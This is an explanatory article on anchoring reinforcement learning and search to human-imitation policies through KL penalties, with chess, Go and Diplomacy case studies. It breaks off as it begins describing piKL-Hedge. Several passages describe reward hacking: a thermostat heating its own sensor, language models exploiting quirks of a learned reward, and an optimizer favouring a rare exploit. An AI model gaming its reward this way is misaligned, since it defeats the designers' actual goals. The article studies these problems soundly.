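# Human-imitation policies as anchors for reinforcement learning and planning

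## What it means to anchor an optimizer to a model of human behavior

Anchoring to human behavior is a machine-learning technique for making a system better at a task while keeping it close to how people do that task. It combines a model that predicts what a person would do with an optimizer that looks for higher-scoring behavior but is penalized for departing from the model. Researchers have applied the technique to board games, simulated driving, robotics and chatbots under various names, using nearly the same formula in each field.

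### Learning from reward and learning from people

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what happens. In reinforcement learning, a system improves its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and shifts probability toward actions that went better than expected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that observes the room's temperature and turns a heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The policy starts as random switching and, after many episodes, settles into heating the room when it is cold. Nobody has to specify how to heat a room, but because only the reward shapes the policy, a thermostat that could warm its own sensor would receive full reward even in a freezing house.

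In a game, the learner also needs opponents or partners. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the other players are copies of the learner. It requires no human data, and it has produced superhuman play in chess and Go.

Behavioral cloning learns only from human data and uses no reward. It is ordinary supervised learning. For each situation that a person faced, the model assigns a probability to every available action, and training adjusts the model so that the action the person took becomes more probable. Repeating this over millions of recorded decisions produces a clone, a policy that imitates the people in the records.

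Clones are often weaker than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points to a chess clone trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, which plays clearly below that level except in the fastest games. The cause may be that the clone doesn't read ahead. In the fastest games people have no time to calculate, so they rely on intuition, which a clone can copy. In slower games they find good moves by reading ahead, and a clone that doesn't do this misses the moves that depend on it.

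Pure optimization has a different problem, which is that it can produce behavior that doesn't work with people. At a four-way stop, copies of a self-play driver could settle on any rule for who goes first, and the rule would work among the copies but fail when a human driver followed a different one. The problem is worse when the score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Lambert describes language models that learned to repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the learned reward gave them high scores. Past some point, called over-optimization, a higher proxy reward goes with a worse true result.

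### The anchored objective

The compromise is to optimize the reward and charge for distance from the clone. In this role the clone is the anchor policy, written τ here; language-model researchers say "reference policy". Write π for the policy under optimization. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) )

KL divergence is the average log ratio of an action's probability under π to its probability under τ, with actions drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping π and τ generally changes the value, so KL is not a true distance.

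If u(a) is the reward that action a brings, the anchored objective is:

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) · u(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The anchor strength λ sets the price of leaving the anchor. A large λ keeps the policy near the clone, and a small one lets it chase reward. (Language-model papers write β for λ.)

This objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a little algebra. Put both terms under one sum:

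J(π) = −λ · Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / [τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)] )

That is almost a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and define π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) / Z, which does add up to 1. Then:

J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which is to say:

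π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers and confirms that the maximum is unique. The argument holds whether an "action" is one chess move or a long sequence of decisions, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole trajectories.

The anchored policy multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising an action's reward by λ multiplies its odds against every other action by e, about 2.7.

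### A worked example

Suppose the clone gives three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so people usually take the worst action and almost never take the best.

| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected reward | KL from anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.155 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
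| λ = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 3.58 |

At λ = 1, the policy is the human one shifted slightly toward higher reward. At λ = 0.2, the most likely action is action 2, which people take fairly often and which has a reasonably high reward. Most users of the method hope for this kind of result, a policy that is clearly better than the clone but still recognizably human. By λ = 0.1, the rare action has most of the probability, and the remaining influence of the human prior is mainly the 16 percent probability of action 2.

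Whether the result in the last row is good depends on whether action 3 is a brilliant move that few people find or a bug in the reward that few people stumble on. Both would have a low τ(a) and a high u(a), so the anchored objective treats them identically.

### The anchor as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution as a Bayesian update. The anchor is the prior, exp(u(a)/λ) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, the optimum doesn't change, and at λ = 1 the exponential factors become 0.37, 0.61 and 1. We can then sample actions from the clone and use these factors as the probabilities of keeping each one. The kept actions have frequencies of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02, which match the λ = 1 row of the table. The anchored optimum is therefore filtered human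 behavior, and λ controls how strict the filter is. About 44 percent of samples are kept at λ = 1, but only about 1.2 percent at λ = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues use this to argue that the penalty does more than compensate for a flawed reward. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or outputs if several tie. A language model would write the same top-scoring sentence every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the target is a distribution that keeps the prior's variety.

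The Bayesian view has limits, though. Fan rightly calls the exponential term a pseudo-likelihood, because it comes from a reward and a λ that a designer chose, not from observed data. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help with choosing such settings.

### Zero stays zero

If τ(a) = 0, then τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) = 0 for any finite reward. In the filtering picture, the clone never proposes the action, so the action is never tested. If the clone in the example had given action 3 zero probability, no value of λ could have raised the expected reward above 0.5.

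*SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, attributes weak exploration to the same property that protects the policy. Because the update multiplies the reference probabilities, probability concentrates on what the reference already favored, and unusual lines of reasoning become less likely.

Real clones rarely output an exact zero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that neural language models usually leave every next word some probability, though a particular long passage can still be extremely unlikely. These small probabilities matter when the reward is faulty, because the clone's protection can fail suddenly as λ falls. We can add a fourth action to the example, an exploit that the clone rates at one in a billion and a faulty reward scores at 2. The optimal policy takes the exploit about 0.2 percent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 98 percent of the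 time at λ = 0.05.

A clone can also be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with clones that output a continuous action and a spread around it. With the clone's average behavior fixed at a level that reached 60 percent of optimal performance, shrinking the spread toward zero made the KL term and the gradients explode. Training became unstable, and returns fell or collapsed. The clone gave almost no probability to actions near its average, so the KL term heavily penalized even small deviations.

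### The two directions of KL

The objective above uses KL(π‖τ), usually called reverse KL, with the optimized policy first. It averages over the actions π takes, so it penalizes π for taking actions that are unlikely under the anchor. The penalty for omitting actions is fairly small. If π never takes action 1, which people choose 70 percent of the time, and keeps the other two actions in their original proportions, the divergence is only 1.2 nats.

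Forward KL, KL(τ‖π), averages over the anchor's actions, so it penalizes π for giving too little probability to things that people do. If π gave action 1 zero probability, the divergence would be infinite. Behavioral cloning minimizes a forward KL from the people to the clone, as Fan shows. This suits a clone, which should cover the whole range of human behavior.

Forward KL behaves quite differently as an anchor penalty. At λ = 0.2, the optimal probabilities in the example are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.74, compared with 0.12, 0.62 and 0.26 under reverse KL. The policy gives the common action only a small probability and puts most of the probability on the rare one, action 3. It would give action 3 about 0.74 even if the clone's probability for it were zero. Reverse KL is therefore the safer direction if the concern is strange behavior that a flawed reward happens to score highly.

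There is little experimental evidence on which direction works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on mathematical reasoning with a small language model and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than was useful. Jacob and colleagues implicitly used forward KL in one of their search methods and used reverse KL in another, and did not find the exact form critical. However, their search in the board game Diplomacy considered at most 30 likely moves drawn from the clone, so a move very unlike human play had little chance of being considered under either direction.

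### Penalties, budgets, starting points and step limits

Several other devices also keep a policy near something, and it is easy to mistake them for a fixed, human anchor with a penalty.

A KL budget is a hard cap on the total KL divergence over a whole episode. For a single decision, it leads to the same family of policies as the penalty. In the example, a cap of 1.10 nats gives the λ = 0.2 row. The two methods differ when the scale of the reward is wrong. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, a penalty with λ = 0.2 behaves as if λ were 0.02, while the capped policy does not change. If the rewards shrink until they are mostly noise, the penalized policy stays close to the human model, while the capped policy still uses its full 1.10 nats to optimize for them. A cap on the total also doesn't limit how much of the divergence occurs at one decision, which matters for anyone who proposes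 total KL as a safety bound. Over a hundred decisions, a cap of 4.6 nats lets a policy match the human model at 99 of them and, at the other, take with certainty an action that the model gives a 1% probability.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in language-model training, an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping once KL reaches a threshold. The penalty produced higher proxy reward at the same KL, but not higher true reward.

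Starting from a human clone constrains a policy much less than keeping it near the clone throughout training, because nothing in the objective refers to human behavior after initialization. Jacob and colleagues measured how often the most probable action of two Diplomacy agents trained by self-play matched the action a person took. The agent that began from a human clone scored 37.8 percent, and the one that began from scratch scored 29.1 percent. Starting from the clone preserved some similarity to human play, but both agents were poor models of people.

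Still, the starting point can influence where training ends up. Lambert reviews work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs tended to find, among the many good solutions to a new task, one close in KL to the starting policy. A strong enough reward can override this tendency. A fixed anchor penalizes distance from the starting policy throughout training, but if the designers periodically replace the anchor with a newer policy, that distance can build up again.

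Finally, anchoring can be confused with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO collects a batch of behavior, then raises the probability of sampled actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It removes the incentive to move any of these probabilities more than a set fraction, say 20 percent, from its value when the batch was collected.

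This limit restricts the size of each step, and its reference point moves with the policy. An action whose probability starts at 0.01 and grows by 20 percent per batch passes 0.83 on the twenty-fifth batch, with every step inside the limit. PPO can therefore move any distance from human behavior in small steps, and language-model training usually adds a separate KL penalty to a fixed reference. Lambert points out that many such runs take only one gradient step per batch, so PPO's own limit never takes effect and the KL penalty restrains the policy instead.

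The algebra works for any fixed anchor τ, including a policy that earlier reinforcement learning has already changed, so an anchor does not always model human behavior. How humanlike the optimized policy remains depends on how closely its anchor matched human behavior.

### What the anchor is for

Designers use a human anchor for three purposes. It keeps the optimized policy compatible with the people who play, drive or talk with it. It keeps learning within the range of behavior where the data can support reward estimates. It also limits how far the optimizer can exploit a proxy reward.

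## Search guided by a model of human moves in chess and Go

Chess computers passed the best human players about two decades ago, but people still play more than a million games a day on the free site Lichess. The site publishes the moves, clock times and players' ratings, so researchers can measure a program's strength from its results and its likeness to people from its human prediction accuracy, which chess researchers call move matching. Ratings use a version of the Elo scale, and most players fall between 1000 and 2000. A player who scores 75 percent against a group of opponents is performing about 193 points above them.

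### Maia: a clone for each level of skill

The usual way to make a chess engine beatable is to limit how far ahead it searches. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether this also makes it play more like a person. Fifteen depth-limited versions of the engine Stockfish matched human moves only 33 to 41 percent of the time, and the strongest versions best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by self-play, reached 46 percent at most. One version matched about 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900, so it did not capture any particular level of play.

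Maia uses the same type of neural network as Leela but learns by behavioral cloning. It consists of nine separate networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. The tests used new games and left out opening moves, which players often memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Each network predicted moves best for players rated close to its training level, with peak accuracies of roughly 51 to 53 percent. No model could get near 100 percent, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

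*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. The improvement was largest for advanced players.

Maia doesn't search ahead, which is probably why its strongest version plays below the people it copies. But Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they imitate when they mostly choose their most probable moves. Weak players lose many games to blunders, but they blunder in different ways. A network trained on thousands of them gives any one blunder a low probability, so its most probable move is often better than the move a typical player would make.

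A model trained to imitate human players averages out some of their mistakes. Stronger players blunder less, so this helps the model less, and more of their strength comes from calculation. As the players' rating rises, the model's strength therefore rises more slowly than theirs, and at a rating of 1900 the model is hundreds of points weaker than the players it imitates.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

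The obvious remedy is to add search to the cloned policy. Monte Carlo tree search, the search method used by the self-play engine AlphaZero, needs a policy that suggests moves and a value function that estimates who will win. Maia has both, since its networks were also trained to predict game results. Its policy is the prior, or anchor, τ. Values range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

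The search builds a tree of possible continuations and keeps two numbers for every move in it: the visit count n(a) and the average value Q(a) of the positions it has led to. It ranks moves by this score:

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant that the designer sets. Each pass through the tree, called a playout or rollout, has three steps:

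1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move, then the opponent's highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree and uses the value function to evaluate it.
3. It goes back along the path, adding one visit to each move and updating each average, with the sign reversed for the opponent.

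After a fixed number of playouts, the program plays the most-visited move or picks one at random, with probability proportional to its visit count.

The second term of the score is a bonus for moves that people often play and that the search has not tried much. The bonus shrinks as a move's visits increase, so the search tries a popular move early but keeps visiting it only if its value stays high. The search tries an unpopular move later, and visits it again only if its first visit gives it a high value.

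### Why this search is an anchored optimizer

Researchers designed the selection formula by hand, without a KL penalty in mind, but Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that it approximately solves an anchored objective.

Let K be the number of legal moves, and let π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (K + N). This is each move's share of the visits, with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. The score then becomes:

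Q(a) + λ · τ(a) / π(a), where λ = c · √N / (K + N)

Visiting a move raises its share and lowers its bonus. The search always visits the move with the highest score, so it keeps pulling down whichever score is on top, and the scores level out. If they all settle at a common value α, the visit shares must be:

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

Now consider the policy that maximizes this objective:

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ‖π)

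The derivative of the objective with respect to π(a) is Q(a) + λ · τ(a) / π(a). Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the objective is at its maximum when this derivative is the same for every move, and the search approaches this condition.

The match is approximate. Grill and colleagues prove that, with the values held fixed, no move's visit share differs from the exact solution by more than (K − 1) / (K + N), where K is the number of legal moves and N is the number of playouts. With 30 legal moves, that bound is 0.003 after 10,000 playouts. After 50 playouts it is 0.36, which guarantees very little.

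The penalty should have a minus sign, but Jacob and colleagues print it with a plus. As printed, it would reward a policy for moving away from human play, and the reward would be infinite for a policy that never made some move that people do make. Their main text also has λ growing in proportion to c√N, whereas it shrinks roughly as c/√N in Grill and colleagues' paper and in Jacob and colleagues' own appendix. If c stays the same, four times as many playouts cut λ in half, so a longer search is held less closely to the anchor. The misprint implies the opposite, which could mislead someone choosing settings. Neither misprint affects the accuracy and win-rate results, because those experiments used the ordinary selection formula.

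The penalty here is the forward KL, which on its own does little to keep a policy away from actions that people never take. The search adds some protection. Jacob and colleagues give each unvisited move the mean value of the moves already tried. The best tried move has at least that value, plus a bonus, while a move with zero human probability gets no bonus and so is never visited once the search has begun. With c = 2, a human probability of one in a thousand gives an untried move a bonus of only 0.014 after 49 visits, so a short search will rarely try such a move either.

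AlphaZero's search has the same mathematical form, but nothing keeps it close to human play, because its prior comes from self-play and each round of training moves that prior toward the latest search results.

### Moderate search improves both strength and likeness

Jacob and colleagues added search to three of the Maia networks. For Go, they trained an imitation network on about 73,000 professional games and tested it on later ones. Each search used 50 playouts. One evaluates the starting position and the other 49 visits are divided among the moves, so λ is about c/7. The accuracy columns show how often the top move matched the human one. The win rates are for each network with search against the same network without it, counting a draw as half a win.

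| c | λ | Accuracy, chess 1100 | Accuracy, chess 1500 | Accuracy, chess 1900 | Accuracy, Go professionals | Win rate, chess 1900 | Win rate, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
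| 1 | 0.14 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

With c = 2, accuracy in predicting the moves of 1900-rated players rises from 53.2 to 54.3 percent, or about one more matching move in every hundred. The search version also scores 88 percent against the plain clone, which corresponds to about 350 Elo points. Strength improves far more than likeness to human play, but both increase, whereas a simple trade-off between them would have reduced likeness.

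Part of the search version's 88 percent score could have come from randomness, since both versions sampled their moves and the plain clone sometimes sampled a poor one. The researchers therefore repeated the match with both versions strongly favoring their most probable moves, and the search version still scored 86.1 percent.

With c = 0.5, the search version wins even more often, but it is less accurate than the plain clone in every column, by almost four points for the 1100 network.

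A small example shows how both effects can arise. Suppose people in some position play move A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent, and that the search values B at 0.10 and C at 0. In one case, A loses a piece a few moves later and has a value of −0.40. In the other, A is a perfectly good move with a value of 0.05. The exact solution gives A and B these probabilities:

| c | A loses a piece: A / B | A is slightly worse than B: A / B |
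|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% / 37% | 60% / 31% |
| 2 | 27% / 61% | 57% / 34% |
| 0.5 | 8% / 86% | 46% / 49% |

With c = 10, the losing move is still the favorite. With c = 2, B overtakes A only when A really loses something, and a strong club player would probably notice the loss too. With c = 0.5, B also overtakes A when the difference is 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points of expected score. Few people can perceive a difference that small, and a value network may not estimate it reliably. Moderately anchored search therefore corrects mistakes that people would have caught by calculating, while weakly anchored search also overrides their ordinary preferences.

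The rest of the data fits this account. The best value of c is 5 for players rated 1100 and 1500 but 2 for players rated 1900, which makes sense if stronger players respond to smaller differences. Search adds 0.2 points of accuracy at 1100, 0.5 at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900. For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2 points in the slowest games tested, where people have more time to calculate. The slow-game figures come from few games, however.

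McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, by contrast, had found that giving Maia 10 playouts lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. More playouts made no difference, so they left search out. The most likely explanation is that their anchor was too weak, since the accuracy of the 1100 network in the table falls steeply once c drops below 2. The programs also differ in their number of playouts and their treatment of untried moves, so c may not be the whole explanation.

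Jacob and colleagues judged how humanlike their chess and Go programs were only by how well the programs predicted human moves, and no person played against them. They then extended their approach to games with simultaneous moves, using an algorithm called piKL-hedge.

### Allie: more search where people think longer

A player may recapture a piece instantly and then spend a minute on the next move, but a search with a fixed number of playouts does the same amount of work for both. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a program that varies the amount of search. Allie is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on 91 million blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Given the moves so far and the players' ratings, it predicts the next move, how long a person would take over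 it, and the result of the game. The correlation between the predicted and actual times was 0.70.

Allie sets the number of playouts in each position in proportion to the predicted thinking time, with an average of 50. More playouts would normally weaken the anchor, so c increases with the square root of the number of playouts, which keeps λ roughly constant. A longer search therefore gives Allie better value estimates without taking it further from human play.

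Four versions of Allie and a Maia program played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The Maia program used whichever network was closest to the opponent's rating. The researchers grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured the gap between how strongly each program performed against a band and the average rating of the opponents in it. The fourth version of Allie always played its top move at a 2500 setting, to test its maximum strength rather than to match opponents.

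| Program | Average gap (Elo) | Largest gap (Elo) | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie plays far below 2500-rated opponents, even though it is given their rating and is trained to imitate players at that level. Adaptive search closes that gap. It uses the same average number of playouts as fixed search but performs about 200 points better at this level, so it helps to search more in positions where people would think longer. Against 1100-rated players, Allie matches its opponents' strength slightly less closely with search than without it, presumably because such players calculate little.

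Move matching barely changed despite these large changes in strength. Allie matched 55.7 percent of human moves without search and 55.9 percent with either kind of search. Adaptive search improved prediction mainly for players rated 2300 and above.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed opponents. For Allie, 28.9 percent strongly agreed that the play was humanlike, compared with 24.8 percent for Maia, and 38.6 percent strongly agreed that it was enjoyable, compared with 27.5 percent for Maia. One opponent, rated 2038, complained that the version without search had dropped a piece for no visible reason, a kind of mistake that a little calculation prevents. Another, who played the adaptive version, found it odd that Allie would trade pieces when it was already a piece behind.

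All the players knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected what they noticed. Many complained about late-game blunders, even though Allie's move prediction was more accurate late in the game than earlier. These findings are compatible, since a program that matches most human endgame moves can still seem strange because of one move that no person would make.

### Human style with superhuman evaluation in KataGo

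In the work on Maia and Allie, human games supplied both the prior and the values, so even the search evaluated positions by how people's games had turned out. According to *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), the open-source Go program KataGo can instead blend a network trained to imitate human players into its superhuman search, to play in a human style. KataGo's developer, David Wu, who also co-wrote the paper by Jacob and colleagues, released the network in 2024. Users can set it to imitate players of a particular rank, or professionals from a particular year.

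Here the human network is τ, the superhuman search provides Q, and the weight on the human network corresponds to λ, so one parameter adjusts both style and strength. As the weight falls, the moves that lose the most value disappear first, while human habits that lose little value remain. However, superhuman values can penalize a move for reasons that no human player of that rank could calculate, so a weight that works with human values may be too low with superhuman ones.

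### Maia-3: better prediction without search

By 2026, an imitation model without search predicted human moves better than Allie did with search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced this model, Maia-3, which matches 57.1 percent of human moves on Allie's test positions. It has 79 million parameters, less than a quarter of Allie's size. On the same test, the original Maia networks score 51.6 percent and Maia-2 scores 52.0 percent.

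The main change is in how the network represents the board. Each of the 64 squares is a separate input, and the network learns which squares are related in a given position, so it can treat two corners joined by an open diagonal as close. It also receives the previous seven positions, which improved accuracy substantially, probably because recent moves reveal the plan a player is following. Extending the history to 31 positions did not improve accuracy significantly further.

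Maia-3 is available in three sizes. The release page from CSSLab, the group behind the model, describes separate settings for the player's rating and the opponent's, and the Maia Chess website gives a rating range of 600 to 2600.

A large human-imitation network such as Maia-3 may do some calculation internally, rather than only recognizing patterns and leaving calculation to search. Maia-3's lead over Allie in move matching increases with the players' rating, and calculation should matter most at high ratings. Monroe and colleagues also cite work by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of learned look-ahead inside a Leela network. Search may therefore have helped the older Maia networks partly by making up for weak pattern recognition. However, Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 only on move matching, which doesn't establish how well it plays. Allie without search predicts moves well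 but can play hundreds of rating points below the people it predicts.

### Matilda: engine evidence for elite players

Maia-3 is less reliable for the very best players, and Carlson found that search still helps a great deal at that level. His system, Matilda, has Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely. A small network trained on strong players' moves then raises or lowers Maia-3's scores for those 16. Its corrections start at zero, so the untrained system behaves exactly like Maia-3.

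Matilda learns from human games how much weight to give the engine's evaluation in each position, whereas Jacob and colleagues use the same λ for every position. Matilda is not an anchored optimizer in the strict sense, because nothing in its training rewards winning.

On blitz games by players rated over 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. With some slower games included, Carlson also measured the average negative log-likelihood, which penalizes giving a low probability to the move actually played. It fell by 0.5 percent for players rated 2500 to 2600, 4.3 percent for those rated 2800 to 2900, and 21.9 percent for those rated above 3000.

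Matilda had trained on more elite games than Maia-3, which might explain the improvement. To check, Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with the engine's evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. Adding the evaluations reduced the penalty by a further 9.6 percent above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's top prediction failed tactically and the player had avoided it. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave nearly the same benefit up to 3000 and a somewhat smaller one above that.

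Another possible explanation is that some of these players were using engines. Between 76 and 98 percent of the unfiltered data above 3000 came from declared bots or accounts that Lichess had flagged for violations. Carlson removed these accounts, leaving 105 players, but the filter could not catch cheaters whom Lichess had missed.

The results from Go make cheating an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. Carlson replaced Maia-3 with KataGo's human network and Stockfish with KataGo's search. Search evidence improved predictions by 1.8 percent for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before professionals could study with superhuman programs. The improvement was 2.2 percent for 2025, a statistically indistinguishable result, and about zero for strong amateurs. The Go models trained on far less data, so the smaller effect than in chess is weak evidence of how much Go players calculate.

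Carlson links this to a long debate in psychology. Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon argued that experts stand out by seeing the right moves to consider. Matilda's results give some support to both recognition and calculation. Even at ratings above 3000, the move played was among Maia-3's top 16 in 99.7 percent of cases, so recognition is nearly always enough to find the candidates. The engine's calculation helps in choosing among them, but only at levels where people calculate well themselves.

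### Predicting people and playing at their level

A program can be good at predicting moves and still be a poor sparring partner. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, compared Maia-3, a new 5.6-billion-parameter version of Allie and his own Chessbook-1 on Lichess games from September 2026, after all three had finished training. He graded each out of 100:

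| Program | Predicting human moves | Matching human strength |
|---|---|---|
| Allie 2.0 | 99 | 48 |
| Chessbook-1 | 96 | 81 |
| Maia-3 | 85 | 56 |

The program that best predicted human moves was the worst at matching human strength. The ranking of the programs calls for some caution, because Marcus designed both the grading and one of the programs, and a third of the positions in his general sample came from bullet games, which are faster than anything in Maia-3's training data. But the mismatch between the two columns agrees with Allie's results against people. Marcus also found that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, as Jacob and colleagues had found with the weakest of the original Maia networks.

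Move matching counts every move equally, even though one bad move can decide a game or reveal that a player is a bot. It also measures only the top choice, so it can miss errors in how often a program makes less likely moves. Games against people test strength more directly, and opponents' opinions can reveal oddities that don't show up in averages. Zhang and colleagues collected both and suggested next running a test in which players do not know whether their opponent is a person or a program. That would also show whether search removes the mistakes that reveal a clone to be a program or introduces new ones.

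## Planning that stays close to human play in Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, a player almost always needs help from other players to win. Playing by its own conventions can therefore make a program lose, whereas a chess program can ignore human habits and still beat people.

### The rules

Seven players each start with three or four armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. On each turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, carry an army across water or support another unit. An attack needs more support than the defense has. Players can support each other's units, so two players working together can take provinces that neither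 could take alone.

In standard Diplomacy, players negotiate between turns. In the version without messages, they can still communicate through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbor's unit to suggest an alliance. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied this version in *No-Press Diplomacy* and trained DipNet, a neural network that imitates human players.

Many games end in a draw, in which case researchers usually score each player by the square of their number of centers, divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three survivors hold 15, 12 and 7 centers, they score 54, 34 and 12 percent. Seven equally good players would each average one-seventh, or 14.3 percent.

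A player's full set of orders for one turn counts as a single action. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average and a player can own up to 17 units, so the number of possible actions often exceeds 10²⁰.

### Why self-play is not enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Well-designed self-play in such a game converges to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. If the game is balanced, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so a program trained this way needs no information about how people play.

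This guarantee doesn't hold when players gain by cooperating. Suppose two allies can attack either Munich or Berlin. One sends an army and the other supports it, and each gains 1 if they choose the same city and 0 if they don't. "Always Munich" and "always Berlin" are both equilibria, because neither ally gains by switching alone. Self-play can settle on either, as with the drivers at the four-way stop. If people attack Munich and the program has learned to attack Berlin, its joint attacks with people always fail. More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the rules favors the human convention.

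In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without human games. DORA has one network that proposes plausible actions and another that estimates each player's final score from a position. On each turn, it computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed actions, plays its own strategy from that equilibrium, and trains both networks on the result. It also looks for new actions by changing the orders of nearby units in actions that work well.

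In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA scored 87 percent over 26 games against top players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. Self-play therefore coped with the enormous number of actions. In the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another:

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
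| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |

Margins here and in later results are one standard error. SearchBot, an earlier agent by Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021), adds a one-turn search to a policy trained to imitate human play. The search has no penalty for departing from that policy, and SearchBot ranked in the top 2 percent of players on a popular Diplomacy website.

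DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, which might only mean that it is weaker, but SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. The clearest evidence comes from matching two DORA runs that used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seed. Each did badly among copies of the other. Since neither is likely to be much stronger, the best explanation is that each run learned its own conventions.

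Letting players talk freely would make the problem worse. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that agents that learned to communicate only through self-play would almost certainly not use English, which the later agent Cicero needed to negotiate with people.

### How piKL-Hedge works

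Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search for chess and Go, but they needed a different algorithm for Diplomacy because its players move simultaneously. Their algorithm, piKL-Hedge, looks for an equilibrium among players who are all penalized for departing from a policy trained to imitate humans. It adds this penalty to hedge, an older method in which players repeatedly adjust their policies toward whatever would have worked best so far.

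For each turn of the game, piKL-Hedge works as follows:

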